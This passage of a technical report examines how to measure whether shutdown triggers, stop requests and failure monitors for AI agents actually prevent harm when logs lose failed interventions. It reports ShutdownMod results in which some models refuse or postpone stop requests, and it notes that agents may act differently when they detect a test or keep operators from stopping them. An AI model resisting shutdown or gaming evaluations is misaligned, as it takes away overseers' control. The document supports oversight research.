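| Harm if all 100 had continued | 2 to 52 | 12 to 22 |

In the strict engineer's log, only 4% of the runs that continued ended in harm. But runs were assigned at random, so both engineers received about equally dangerous ones, and the lenient engineer's results show that at least 12% of paused runs would end in harm if they continued. Leaving aside chance differences between the two groups, the rate must be between 12% and 22% to fit both logs. Pooling the runs that continued gives 14 harms in 140, or 10%, which is too low.

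Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when this reasoning is valid. They treat the choice of reviewer as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Three conditions must hold among runs with the same recorded features:

- Relevance: reviewers differ in how readily they let runs continue.
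- Independence: the assignment of reviewers has nothing to do with hidden features of the run or with how it would end.
- Exclusion: the reviewer affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to stop or continue.

These conditions give a range like the one above. Chen, Li and Mao need a further assumption to get a single value. In this example, the assumption is that the runs on which the engineers would disagree are as dangerous on average as paused runs in general. The lenient engineer let 40 more runs continue and saw 10 more harms, so the estimate would be 25%. This is above the range's upper limit of 22%, so the assumption must be false here. It will often be false for competent reviewers, who tend to agree on clearly safe and clearly dangerous runs and disagree on borderline ones.

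The researchers tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers with different standards, randomly assigned one to each loan, and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers turned down. The version that uses ranges predicted repayment more accurately than models trained only on the visible outcomes, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on information missing from the data. It even did better than the single-value version when the further assumption was true, perhaps because the single value depends on a ratio that is hard to estimate.

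When people review AI agents, any of the three conditions could fail. Difficult runs may go to senior engineers, and the night shift may see mostly scheduled jobs, which would make the assignment non-random. A reviewer who lets a run continue may first revoke a credential, or may keep watching and step in later, so the outcome would depend on more than the initial decision. And if all the reviewers follow the same checklist, their decisions may not differ enough to reveal any bias.

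An automatic trigger with a fixed threshold provides no variation either. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses a gate that decides which of an agent's proposed actions to carry out, and notes that choosing randomly among actions above the threshold reveals nothing about those below it, which the gate never carries out. There is also little data on how much human reviewers of agents differ. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies interventions in agent runs, but a rule-based program made them. Human annotators agreed with the program's verdicts, but a single program cannot show how human reviewers differ from one another.

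The comparison of engineers estimates *h*₀, the chance of harm if the run continues. To detect missing records of failed interventions, a developer needs to compare teams that differ in which records they keep. Suppose two teams use the same trigger on similar runs, and each has stopped 100. The first kept records of 95, including 17 failures, so its failure rate is between 17% and 22%. The second kept records of 82, including 2 failures, so its rate is between 2% and 20%. If the teams' runs are alike, the true rate is between 17% and 20%, although the rate in the second team's remaining records is 2.4%. Neither comparison can show what would have happened if a run that every reviewer stops had continued, or how a run ended if every team would have discarded its record.

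### Extrapolating from the cases that remain

A developer could also use the remaining episodes to predict the missing outcomes. Lenders face the same problem because they don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two common responses. One is to train and test only on accepted applicants. The other, reject inference, is to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, for example by extrapolating from accepted ones. The paper's own method also extrapolates, and it assumes that the lender's decision is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded features. For a trigger, the equivalent assumption is that the failed interventions still in the log are typical of the missing ones in similar situations.

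When that assumption is false, a model can rank cases in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Doctors confirm the condition with an invasive test of the heart's arteries, but they also use the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained three models to predict from the ECG which tested patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Their records came from an emergency department and included 2,437 visits that led to the invasive test and 65,854 that led to neither that test nor an exercise-type stress test.

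Among tested patients, the models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing. Schubert and colleagues explain that patients with a normal ECG usually get the invasive test only if they also have another worrying sign, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. Something similar could happen if engineers stopped runs with unremarkable logs only after a colleague phoned to say the backups were broken. A model trained on the stopped runs might then learn that an unremarkable log is a sign of danger.

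The models predicted surgery in one group and cardiac events in the other, so the change of outcome may explain part of the fall. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained models for different diagnoses on 14,367 ECGs from a Chinese hospital, then evaluated them all on the same outcome in the same untested patients. Models for three types of heart attack had an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Cardiac events followed in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it scored lowest and 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because one of the three types of heart attack can also occur with a normal ECG.

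In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues also gave some cases more weight to make up for similar ones that were missing. Weights based only on the variables available to the model did not prevent the reversal, but weights that included the hidden reasons for testing did. A developer who extrapolates from a log assumes that no such hidden reasons exist, and cannot confirm this from the log. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that, in general, the data needed to check an assumption about missing data are themselves missing.

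### When experts agree

Extrapolation is least reliable where experts always make the same decision, because no similar cases have visible outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes trusting the experts in those cases. The method trains a model to predict the experts' decision. If the predicted chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, the method fills in the outcome the experts evidently expected. For example, if every engineer stops an agent that has logged in with a stolen administrator credential, the developer would label such runs "harm if not stopped".

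The researchers tried this method on reports to a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. They used the first report about each of 47,305 children. The method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could confidently predict few of the decisions not to investigate. It helped considerably in a second test, where the researchers altered the data so that the staff's confident decisions were always correct. This shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge when the experts are right, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

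If the experts share a mistake, the method copies it into the training data, and no recorded outcome will contradict it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave this problem to future work. It would be particularly serious for failed interventions. If every engineer believes the stop command always works, the method will label the missing shutdowns as successes and reproduce the bias the developer is trying to find.

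### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can also estimate missing outcomes case by case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest, all treated at one American hospital. The hospital knew whether 1,068 of them had recovered. Nobody knows whether the other 1,429 would have regained consciousness with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support or because organ failure or another cardiac arrest intervened.

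Between three and five experts read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more likely than not, and most of their ratings were 1% or lower. The researchers then trained models that gave different weight to the known outcomes and the experts' estimates:

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
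|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models have practically identical AUCs, but the first model's predictions for the uncertain patients differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average. The third model's predictions are close to the experts' because it predicts a low chance of recovery for almost everyone, although 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. The third model's Brier score on the patients with known outcomes is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

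The study cannot show which model is right about the uncertain patients. The experts may be too pessimistic, and doctors' pessimism is one reason they withdraw life support. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as evidence of what experts believe and report results for the two groups of patients separately.

A developer could ask several engineers to read each stopped run in a trigger's training logs up to the stop command and estimate the chance of harm if the agent had continued. For runs with missing outcomes, they would also estimate the chance that the stop failed. The developer could check their judgement by including runs with known outcomes and hiding the endings. But even engineers who did well on those runs might do badly on the others, where the outcome may be missing because the stop failed in a way nobody expected.

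## Measuring the missing outcomes

A developer who can run new experiments can record the missing outcomes instead of estimating or bounding them. The most direct way is to run each task twice, once with the intervention and once without it.

### Running each task twice

Vasudev and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, used this design in *The Intervention Paradox*, a preprint from February 2026. Every task falls into one of four cells:

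| | Fails with the intervention | Succeeds with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | Failed both times | Recovery |
| **Succeeds without it** | Disruption | Succeeded both times |

The failure rate *p* is the share of tasks that fail without the intervention. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that become successes with it, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successes that become failures. The intervention therefore changes the success rate by

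*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). If an intervention rescues 20% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones, it helps only when the agent fails more than a third of the time (0.1/0.3).

If "fail" means that harm occurred, *p* is the average of *h*₀, and the formula gives the average of *h*₀ − *h*₁. Paired runs can therefore directly measure the benefit of intervening.

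The experiment used a critic, a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run.

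The researchers tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), GAIA (research tasks for AI assistants) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities. Each cell below gives the success rate without intervention, then with the best of the four variants:

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
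|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA, although the critic's AUC for that agent was 0.90. Repeated rollbacks often used up its allotted steps, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%. The same thing sometimes happened to Qwen. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it had the correct answer immediately, but an intervention made it search. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

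Interventions raised success rates only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail and there is little to disrupt. The largest gain was 2.8 points (*p* = 0.014 in a one-sided test). The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, so Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain as evidence that the effect is positive, but not as a reliable estimate of its size.

Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points. Qwen's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed.

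### How much a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 paired tasks before switching an intervention on. In their own pilot, which used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time. With *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, the threshold was about 82%. The failure rate was above the threshold, so they predicted a gain, and the full test on 202 tasks showed one.

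The forecast was less accurate about the size of the gain. In the full test, Qwen failed 94% of the time without intervention. With the pilot's *r* and *d*, that implies a gain of about 8 percentage points, but the four variants gained between 1 and 3. This is probably because *d* was estimated from very few runs. The published percentages are consistent with 150 pairs (each task run three times), in which the agent succeeded without intervention only 16 times and the intervention disrupted 9 of those successes. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 16 is about 30% to 80%, and accounting for the repeated tasks would make it wider.

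Recoveries and disruptions also happen by chance, since an agent may fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next without any intervention. On HotPotQA, always picking the better of two completed runs would raise Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%. If neither run had an intervention, rerunning 100 tasks would on average turn 11 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. One set of 100 paired tasks had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, which is not far from those averages.

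This noise cancels out of the net change but inflates both *r* and *d*, so a threshold calculated from them may be wrong at a different failure rate. A developer can reduce the problem by pairing some uninterrupted runs with each other, or by starting many runs from the same point.

The paper's counts are not fully consistent either. An appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA together, which would leave the model's success rate almost unchanged, but the text gives 7.3 disruptions for every recovery. The measured success rates are therefore more reliable evidence than the recovery and disruption rates.

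### The same pilot with failures deleted

Suppose a developer ran this pilot and then lost some of the failures. A curation rule might drop tasks that failed both times because they look too hard for the agent, but keep disruptions because engineers collect them as bugs. The first row below uses the pilot's rates. The other rows are our own calculations, not the paper's. The last column applies each pair of rates to an agent that fails half its tasks.

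| Pairs left in the data | *r* | *d* | Threshold | Forecast change at 50% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 56% | 82% | −22 points |
| All except those that failed both times | 100% | 56% | 36% | +22 points |
| Failed interventions kept a third as often as successes | 29% | 30% | 51% | about 0 |
| No failed interventions | 100% | 0% | 0% | +50 points |

In the second row, the only remaining tasks that fail without the intervention are those that succeed with it, so the intervention appears to fix every failure. The developer would switch on an intervention that loses 22 points, believing that it gains 22. If the disruptions are missing too, intervening seems worthwhile for any agent that ever fails.

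These figures measure task success. A shutdown always ends the task, so by that measure its recovery rate is zero and its disruption rate is 100%. A developer evaluating a shutdown trigger would have to count harm instead, and no study appears to report recovery and disruption rates for shutdowns in terms of harm.

### Inserting a stop request into a recorded run

Paired runs need an environment that can restart from the same point. Where that takes too many resources, a developer can reuse recorded runs. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cuts a recorded run at a chosen point, adds a request to stop, and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The check matters because an agent that cannot tell whether a request is genuine may have good reason to ignore it.

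The researchers tested seven models with six versions of the request, inserted at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. The recordings came from two benchmarks and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

| Source of the recordings | Stopped | Did not comply | No clear decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
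| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat (developer conversations) | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The study's main measure is non-compliance, but a developer who wants to know how often a stop request works should also count unclear responses, since the agent did not stop in those cases either. On Terminal-Bench, that is about one response in ten. The rate varies widely by model, with individual models stopping between 72% and nearly 100% of the time.

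Timing had no consistent effect. Non-compliance rose towards the end of SWE-bench recordings, fell towards the end of Terminal-Bench ones and hardly changed on SWE-chat. A developer who measured how compliance changes with delay on one kind of work therefore could not apply the result to another.

Even this experiment has missing outcomes, because the researchers excluded 2.4% of the Terminal-Bench responses for a formatting fault. For one model, they excluded 7.9%. Since they counted the exclusions, we can calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the overall stop rate. It would be 88.2% if none of the excluded responses would have been stops and 90.5% if all of them would have been.

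A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues therefore asked two other models how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. With the stop request included, the benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average, and the SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79. Genuine deployment transcripts in a reference collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real use. But the scores came from outside judges, so they don't measure what the tested models recognised.

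### What a recording can and cannot reproduce

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, by Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), explains when replaying old data is valid. A researcher can test a new image classifier on old photographs, because the photographs and the correct answers don't depend on what the classifier does. In general, replay works if the researcher knows every step that leads from the change to the outcome.

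For an inserted stop request, the first of those steps is the model's reply, and the recording contains what the model needs to produce one. The later steps are missing from the recording. ShutdownMod blocks the agent's commands, so they never affect a database or a server, and the paper notes that a reply agreeing to stop does not establish that a process has shut down for good. The SWE-chat test restores the saved code but not the exact state of the developer's machine. It also starts when the stop request arrives, so it cannot detect an agent that would have kept its operator from sending one.

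*h*₁ therefore depends partly on the compliance rate. In the furniture-rental example, suppose the agent obeys a stop request at step 6 in 97% of cases. If harm follows in 5% of the runs that stop and 71% of those that don't, *h*₁ is about 7% (0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.71). Even perfect compliance would make little difference at step 7.

### Letting chance decide

Live systems have the real database, delays and engineers, but nobody can run the same live situation twice. If runs are stopped at random, the stopped and continued runs are alike on average, so a developer can compare the two groups. Meta's trial of Wink used this principle by assigning traffic at random.

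The chance of stopping does not have to be the same for every run. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability of intervening in situation *x*. Inverse-probability weighting divides each observed outcome by the probability of the choice that revealed it. With *n* runs, the estimated rate of harm if every run had been stopped is

(1/*n*) Σ *A*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *e*(*x*ᵢ),

and the estimate if none had been stopped is

(1/*n*) Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ / (1 − *e*(*x*ᵢ)).

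In an invented example, a trigger stops risky runs with a probability of 90% and mild ones with a probability of 20%:

| | 1,000 risky runs | 1,000 mild runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 900, of which 270 end in harm | 200, of which 10 end in harm |
| Continued | 100, of which 60 end in harm | 800, of which 80 end in harm |

Stopping appears to increase harm until the runs are weighted. Harm followed in 280 of 1,100 stopped runs (25%) and 140 of 900 continued ones (16%). Weighting counts each risky run that continued as ten, because nine others like it were stopped. With weights, stopping every run instead of none halves the estimated rate of harm, from (60/0.1 + 80/0.8)/2,000, or 35%, to (270/0.9 + 10/0.2)/2,000, or 17.5%.

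The second formula fails if the trigger always fires above a threshold, because *e*(*x*) is 1 for those runs and the formula divides by zero. The log contains no continued runs above the threshold to represent the stopped ones, which is a failure of overlap. Below the threshold, *e*(*x*) is 0 and the log contains no stopped runs.

Bottou and colleagues solved this problem for Microsoft's Bing search engine by randomizing the threshold. An advertisement's score had to reach this threshold for the ad to appear in the most prominent position. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the usual threshold by a random number, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers could then use 22 million pages collected over five weeks to estimate how many clicks and how much revenue other thresholds would have produced.

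A few runs with very small probabilities can dominate a weighted average. Bottou and colleagues left out cases whose weights exceeded a set maximum and added a worst-case allowance for what those cases might have contributed. If this allowance is the main source of uncertainty, more data of the same kind won't help much, and the developer should randomize more widely.

### A check on the randomized log

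Weighting corrects for which episodes were stopped, but it does not restore deleted outcomes. If every failed intervention is missing, the weighted estimate of *h*₁ is still zero. Randomization does, however, make the missing outcomes easier to notice.

*Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) describes a check for the logs of recommendation systems. Inverse-probability weighting requires that every action had some chance of being chosen and that the log gives the true probabilities. If both are true, the average weight should be close to 1. Other software can break these conditions, for example by removing adult content after the recommender has chosen it. With a trigger, a second safeguard might do the same by stopping runs that the experiment had selected to continue.

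The check can also reveal missing failures. Suppose a developer stops half of 1,000 runs at random and 100 of the 500 stops fail. If the log drops those 100 runs, it contains 900 runs, of which 400 were stopped. Each stopped run has a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, so the average weight for stopping is 800/900, or 0.89, instead of the expected 1. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If only 5 stops had failed and disappeared, the average would be 0.995, too close to 1 to distinguish from ordinary variation.

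London and Joachims tested the method only on artificial data, and they note that some faults leave the average at 1. For example, the method would not detect missing runs if the log had lost stopped runs and continued runs at the same rate.

### When withholding a shutdown is unacceptable

Randomization can cause avoidable harm. If the furniture-rental firm let one in twenty of its 200 runs at step 6 continue, it would gain ten observations of *h*₀. About seven of those runs would end in harm, compared with at most one if it had stopped them all. Customers would lose records, without being asked, so that the firm could improve its estimate.

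This objection is strongest when the developer has good reason to think the shutdown works. It is weaker when that is uncertain, as with the kidney alerts, or when stopping may do damage, as in the transfer of account balances.

But the firm can measure failed interventions without withholding any. Above the threshold, the trigger always fires, so *h*₀ is unknown, but the firm can learn *h*₁ by following every stopped run until its outcome is clear. Below the threshold, the log shows *h*₀, and the firm can learn *h*₁ by stopping a few additional runs at random. These extra stops waste some work, and they are unsafe only where stopping itself can do damage.

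Withholding is needed only to measure *h*₀ in live runs that the trigger would stop. A new trigger can run silently, recording when it would have fired but taking no action. This is the same as withholding unless an older safeguard remains in place, and it does not measure *h*₁. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) examined virtual alerts of this kind for a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. At the lowest threshold, 2.4% of alerts were correct when every hourly alert was counted, and 5.9% when only the first was. Neither figure could be compared with trial results because the data were retrospective.

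Several other designs avoid letting a dangerous run continue freely:

| Design | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: run both choices on an isolated copy of the system | *h*₀ and *h*₁ in the copy | Delays, queues and people that the copy lacks |
| Random timing: stop at once or after a short delay | How quickly stopping loses its effect | What happens if nobody stops the run |
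| Random choice near the threshold | *h*₀ and *h*₁ for borderline runs | Runs far above or below the threshold |
| Drill: issue a real stop during a harmless task | Whether the stop command and the engineer respond in time | The chance of harm in real emergencies |

A sandbox suits the most dangerous cases. The firm could give its agent a copy of the customer database, let it reach step 6, and continue from there many times, with and without a stop. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

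Random timing provides the information most needed to decide whether a trigger should act now or wait. But the delay has to be shorter than the time the agent needs to do damage. In the database run, a one-step delay would give the agent time to send the delete command, so it would be safer to randomize between two earlier points, such as steps 5 and 6.

The developer gives up little by randomly choosing whether to stop runs near the threshold if stopping and continuing have about the same expected loss there. That may not be true of a threshold on a harm score. The results also apply only to borderline runs. If the firm varied its threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, it would learn nothing about *h*₀ for runs that score 0.93, because the trigger would still stop them all.

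Drills test the actual shutdown and escalation systems. A firm could have an agent delete dummy records from the live database, fire the trigger partway through, and count the deletions that happen afterwards. To test an escalation, the firm could page the engineer on duty and time her response. She would have to believe the alert might be real, since people who know about a drill may answer faster. Drills could show how often a stop command fails to arrive, but not how often a successful stop came too late in a real run, because the firm chooses when to stop the agent in a drill.

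A sensible programme would use more than one design. The firm could follow up every real shutdown to measure *h*₁, use a sandbox to estimate *h*₀ for dangerous runs, and randomize only among borderline runs.

### Using the stopped runs as well

If withholding shutdowns is risky, a trial will have few runs without one. Only those runs show directly how well a harm score predicts what happens without intervention. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2026) developed a way to also use cases where the intervention took place. They studied hospital programmes that try to prevent readmissions. Hospitals often choose patients for these programmes by a fixed rule, such as a risk index above 10, so treated and untreated patients have no risk scores in common. Pausing a programme to collect data would leave its staff without work, whereas randomizing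 who is enrolled keeps the number of interventions the same.

The goal is to estimate a model's AUC for the outcomes that would occur without the intervention. The standard method calculates the AUC in the control group only. A naive alternative averages this AUC with one from the treated group, but the intervention has changed some of that group's outcomes.

Nuisance parameter weighting replaces the second AUC with one that imitates an untreated group. It does this in two ways and averages the results:

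- The first ignores the outcomes of treated cases. It uses a model of *h*₀, fitted to the control group, to split each case. A stopped run with an *h*₀ of 0.71 would count as 0.71 of a harmful run and 0.29 of a harmless one.
- The second starts from the outcomes that treated cases actually had, then corrects them with an estimate of how much the intervention changes the chance of harm in each situation.

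The method has to estimate *h*₀ and this effect, which are called "nuisance parameters" because neither is its final goal. The result is unbiased if assignment was random and both estimates are unbiased. The method also needs the outcomes of the treated cases, so missing data on failed interventions would distort the result.

Chen and colleagues also work out when the naive average picks the wrong model. Suppose model 1 has the higher naive AUC. It is actually the worse model if

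naive AUC of model 1 − naive AUC of model 2 < β(σ₁ − σ₂).

(This condition comes from the proof; the printed theorem has a different inequality.) Here σ measures how closely a model's ranking follows *h*₁ − *h*₀, the change in harm that the intervention causes, so it is larger for a model that gives its highest scores where intervening helps least. The multiplier β equals π/(μ₁(1 − μ₁)), where π is the share of cases treated and μ₁ is the rate of harm among them. The naive average therefore favours models that pick out cases the intervention cannot save. For a shutdown trigger, these would be runs where it is already too late for stopping to prevent harm.

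The researchers tested the method on three datasets. In the first, an artificial one, they knew the true AUC of 65 models and estimated it from samples of 200 cases. The new method had smaller errors than the standard one for every model when the nuisance parameters were estimated well, and for most models when they were estimated poorly.

The second contained 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratories had tested each infection against two antibiotics, so the researchers could simulate a trial in which they knew both outcomes. In samples of up to 1,000 patients, the method ranked 31 models more accurately than the standard method did. The naive average did worse than the standard method.

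The third was a real trial of follow-up phone calls to 1,518 discharged patients. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than its existing index. The standard method needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, while the new method needed 200. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows the true difference between the model and the index. The naive average, which is biased, also needed fewer patients than the standard method, about 500.

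For a trigger, this would make a small trial more informative about *h*₀. The developer still has to get *h*₁ from the outcomes of the stopped runs.

### Reusing a trial after retraining

Developers retrain triggers and cannot run a new trial for every version. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from one trial can be used to estimate, or at least bound, the effect of a later model.

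Suppose a trial of an automatic shutdown compared an old trigger with no trigger. The runs without a trigger show what would happen when a new trigger would not fire, and the runs with the old trigger show what would happen when both triggers would fire at the same moment. If the new trigger would do something tested in neither group in only 5% of runs, its overall rate of harm is uncertain by at most 5 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

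Escalations are more complicated, because an engineer who has received many false alarms may ignore a correct one. The same alert could then get different responses depending on which trigger sent it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes et al., 2026) allows for this by assuming that people trust a model more when it performs better on similar cases. Greater trust makes the model's correct predictions more useful and its mistakes more harmful. The paper also assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one.

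The second assumption can fail for a trigger. For example, an alert might correctly report that an agent used an unauthorised login, and the engineer might then stop the agent halfway through a transfer that would have finished safely. The trial data can show that the assumption is false if outcomes were better with a model that was wrong about a kind of case than with one that was right about it. Finding no such result does not prove the assumption true.

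The method also works best when someone can find out the correct answer for every case, whatever action followed. A reviewer can check later whether a login was authorised, but not whether a stopped run would have caused harm.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the firm runs 300 drills and the shutdown works every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero.

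With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. At that confidence level, it takes 59 trials without a failure to show that a shutdown fails at most 5% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails at most 0.1% of the time. For a limit of 1%, a single failure raises the number of trials needed from about 300 to about 470.

Estimating the rate of more common failures also takes a fair number of trials if the decision is close. In the cloud-server example, harm follows 30% of late stops, and early stopping becomes cheaper when that rate exceeds about 25%. The firm would have to follow about 320 late stops to their outcomes to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points.

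The trials have to be independent. If the firm runs 30 drills on each of 10 servers, and shutdowns fail only on servers with a faulty network setting, it has tested only 10 independent cases. With no failures, the upper limit for the share of faulty servers is 26%. The same applies to ShutdownMod, where four of the seven models showed no non-compliance in nearly 3,000 SWE-chat responses each, but those responses came from 50 recorded sessions. If we treat the sessions as the independent trials, up to about 6% of similar sessions could still contain a request that the model would not follow.

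A limit estimated from drills applies only to the mix of situations those drills covered. If none of the 300 drills involved an agent with a background process, the 1% limit does not apply to such agents.

Missing outcomes matter even more when failures are rare. If the firm loses track of 10 of its 300 drills, all 10 could have failed, so the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 6%. The firm would learn more by finding out what happened in those 10 drills than by running another 300.

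## Auditing the learned trigger

Complete data do not guarantee a good trigger, so a developer also has to examine the rule that training produced. This is difficult with a neural network, whose rule is spread over thousands of numbers. PrefixGuard, the failure monitor discussed earlier, offers a partial solution. Huang and colleagues build a small, readable diagram of the same runs alongside the network.

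### How PrefixGuard predicts failure

Huang and colleagues used about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks, in which agents browse websites, serve customers, work at a command line or do a mix of other tasks. They describe no interventions in these runs, so the monitor estimates *h*₀, the chance of failure if the agent carries on.

The monitor processes a run in three stages:

1. A program turns each step into a record with fields such as the tool the agent called, the arguments and the result.
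2. A small network sorts the records into 16 or 32 event types. The types have no names, and two different tools can fall under the same type if that helps to predict failure.
3. A second network reads the events in order and updates a risk score after each one. It keeps a memory of earlier events, so the same event can raise the risk in one run and not in another.

The training labels depend on a horizon that the developer chooses. With a horizon of three steps, a partial run counts as dangerous only if the run fails within three more steps. In the eight-step database run, steps 5 to 8 count as dangerous and steps 1 to 4 as safe. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run counts as dangerous.

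The researchers then set the threshold using successful runs that they had kept out of training. For the 136 such runs on the website tasks, they took the highest score in each run and placed the threshold just above the 124th lowest of these scores, so at most 12 runs would have set off an alarm. If future successful runs resemble these, the false-alarm rate should average no more than 10%. On the customer-service tasks, the rate was somewhat higher, between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on the horizon.

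With this threshold, PrefixGuard raised an alarm before the end of 56.1% of failed runs on the website tasks and 93.0% on the customer-service tasks, averaged over horizons. The other two benchmarks fell in between. These recall figures mean little without the warning time. A much simpler detector, which looks for unusual combinations of actions, caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it fired. PrefixGuard's average was 15% to 39%, counting missed runs as zero, but its warnings could still be short. With a three-step horizon on the website tasks, it caught 51% of failed runs, and about 7% of the run remained in those it caught.

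### Turning the runs into a readable machine

The diagram shows a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a coin moves a turnstile from "locked" to "unlocked", and a push moves it back.

Huang and colleagues start by arranging all the event sequences in a branching tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a branch. At each point in the tree, they record how many partial runs end there and what share of them fail within the horizon. They merge two points, *u* and *v*, if their failure rates are close enough and the same next event leads to similar rates from both. "Close enough" means

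|*r*ᵤ − *r*ᵥ| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√*n*ᵤ + 1/√*n*ᵥ),

where *r* is the failure rate at a point and *n* is the number of partial runs that end there. After merging, the machines had between 5.0 and 32.3 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon. They kept 90.9% of the network's score on a standard measure of how well a model ranks failing partial runs above safe ones.

In one example, two agents try to help a customer whose phone cannot send picture messages. Both runs pass through the same states at first. The successful agent then switches the phone from 2G to a faster network and stays in a low-risk state. The other agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, repeats earlier repairs and enters a state with a 96.5% risk at step 13 of 20. A reader can see where the runs diverge and look up the reason in the logs.

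However, the machine is a second model of the runs and does not reproduce the network's decisions exactly. When the researchers chose the alarm states that best matched the network's alarms, the machine reproduced 71% to 98% of those alarms. On the website tasks, the network had not raised 24% to 63% of the machine's alarms, depending on the horizon. An auditor who reads the machine therefore still has to compare it with the trigger that is running.

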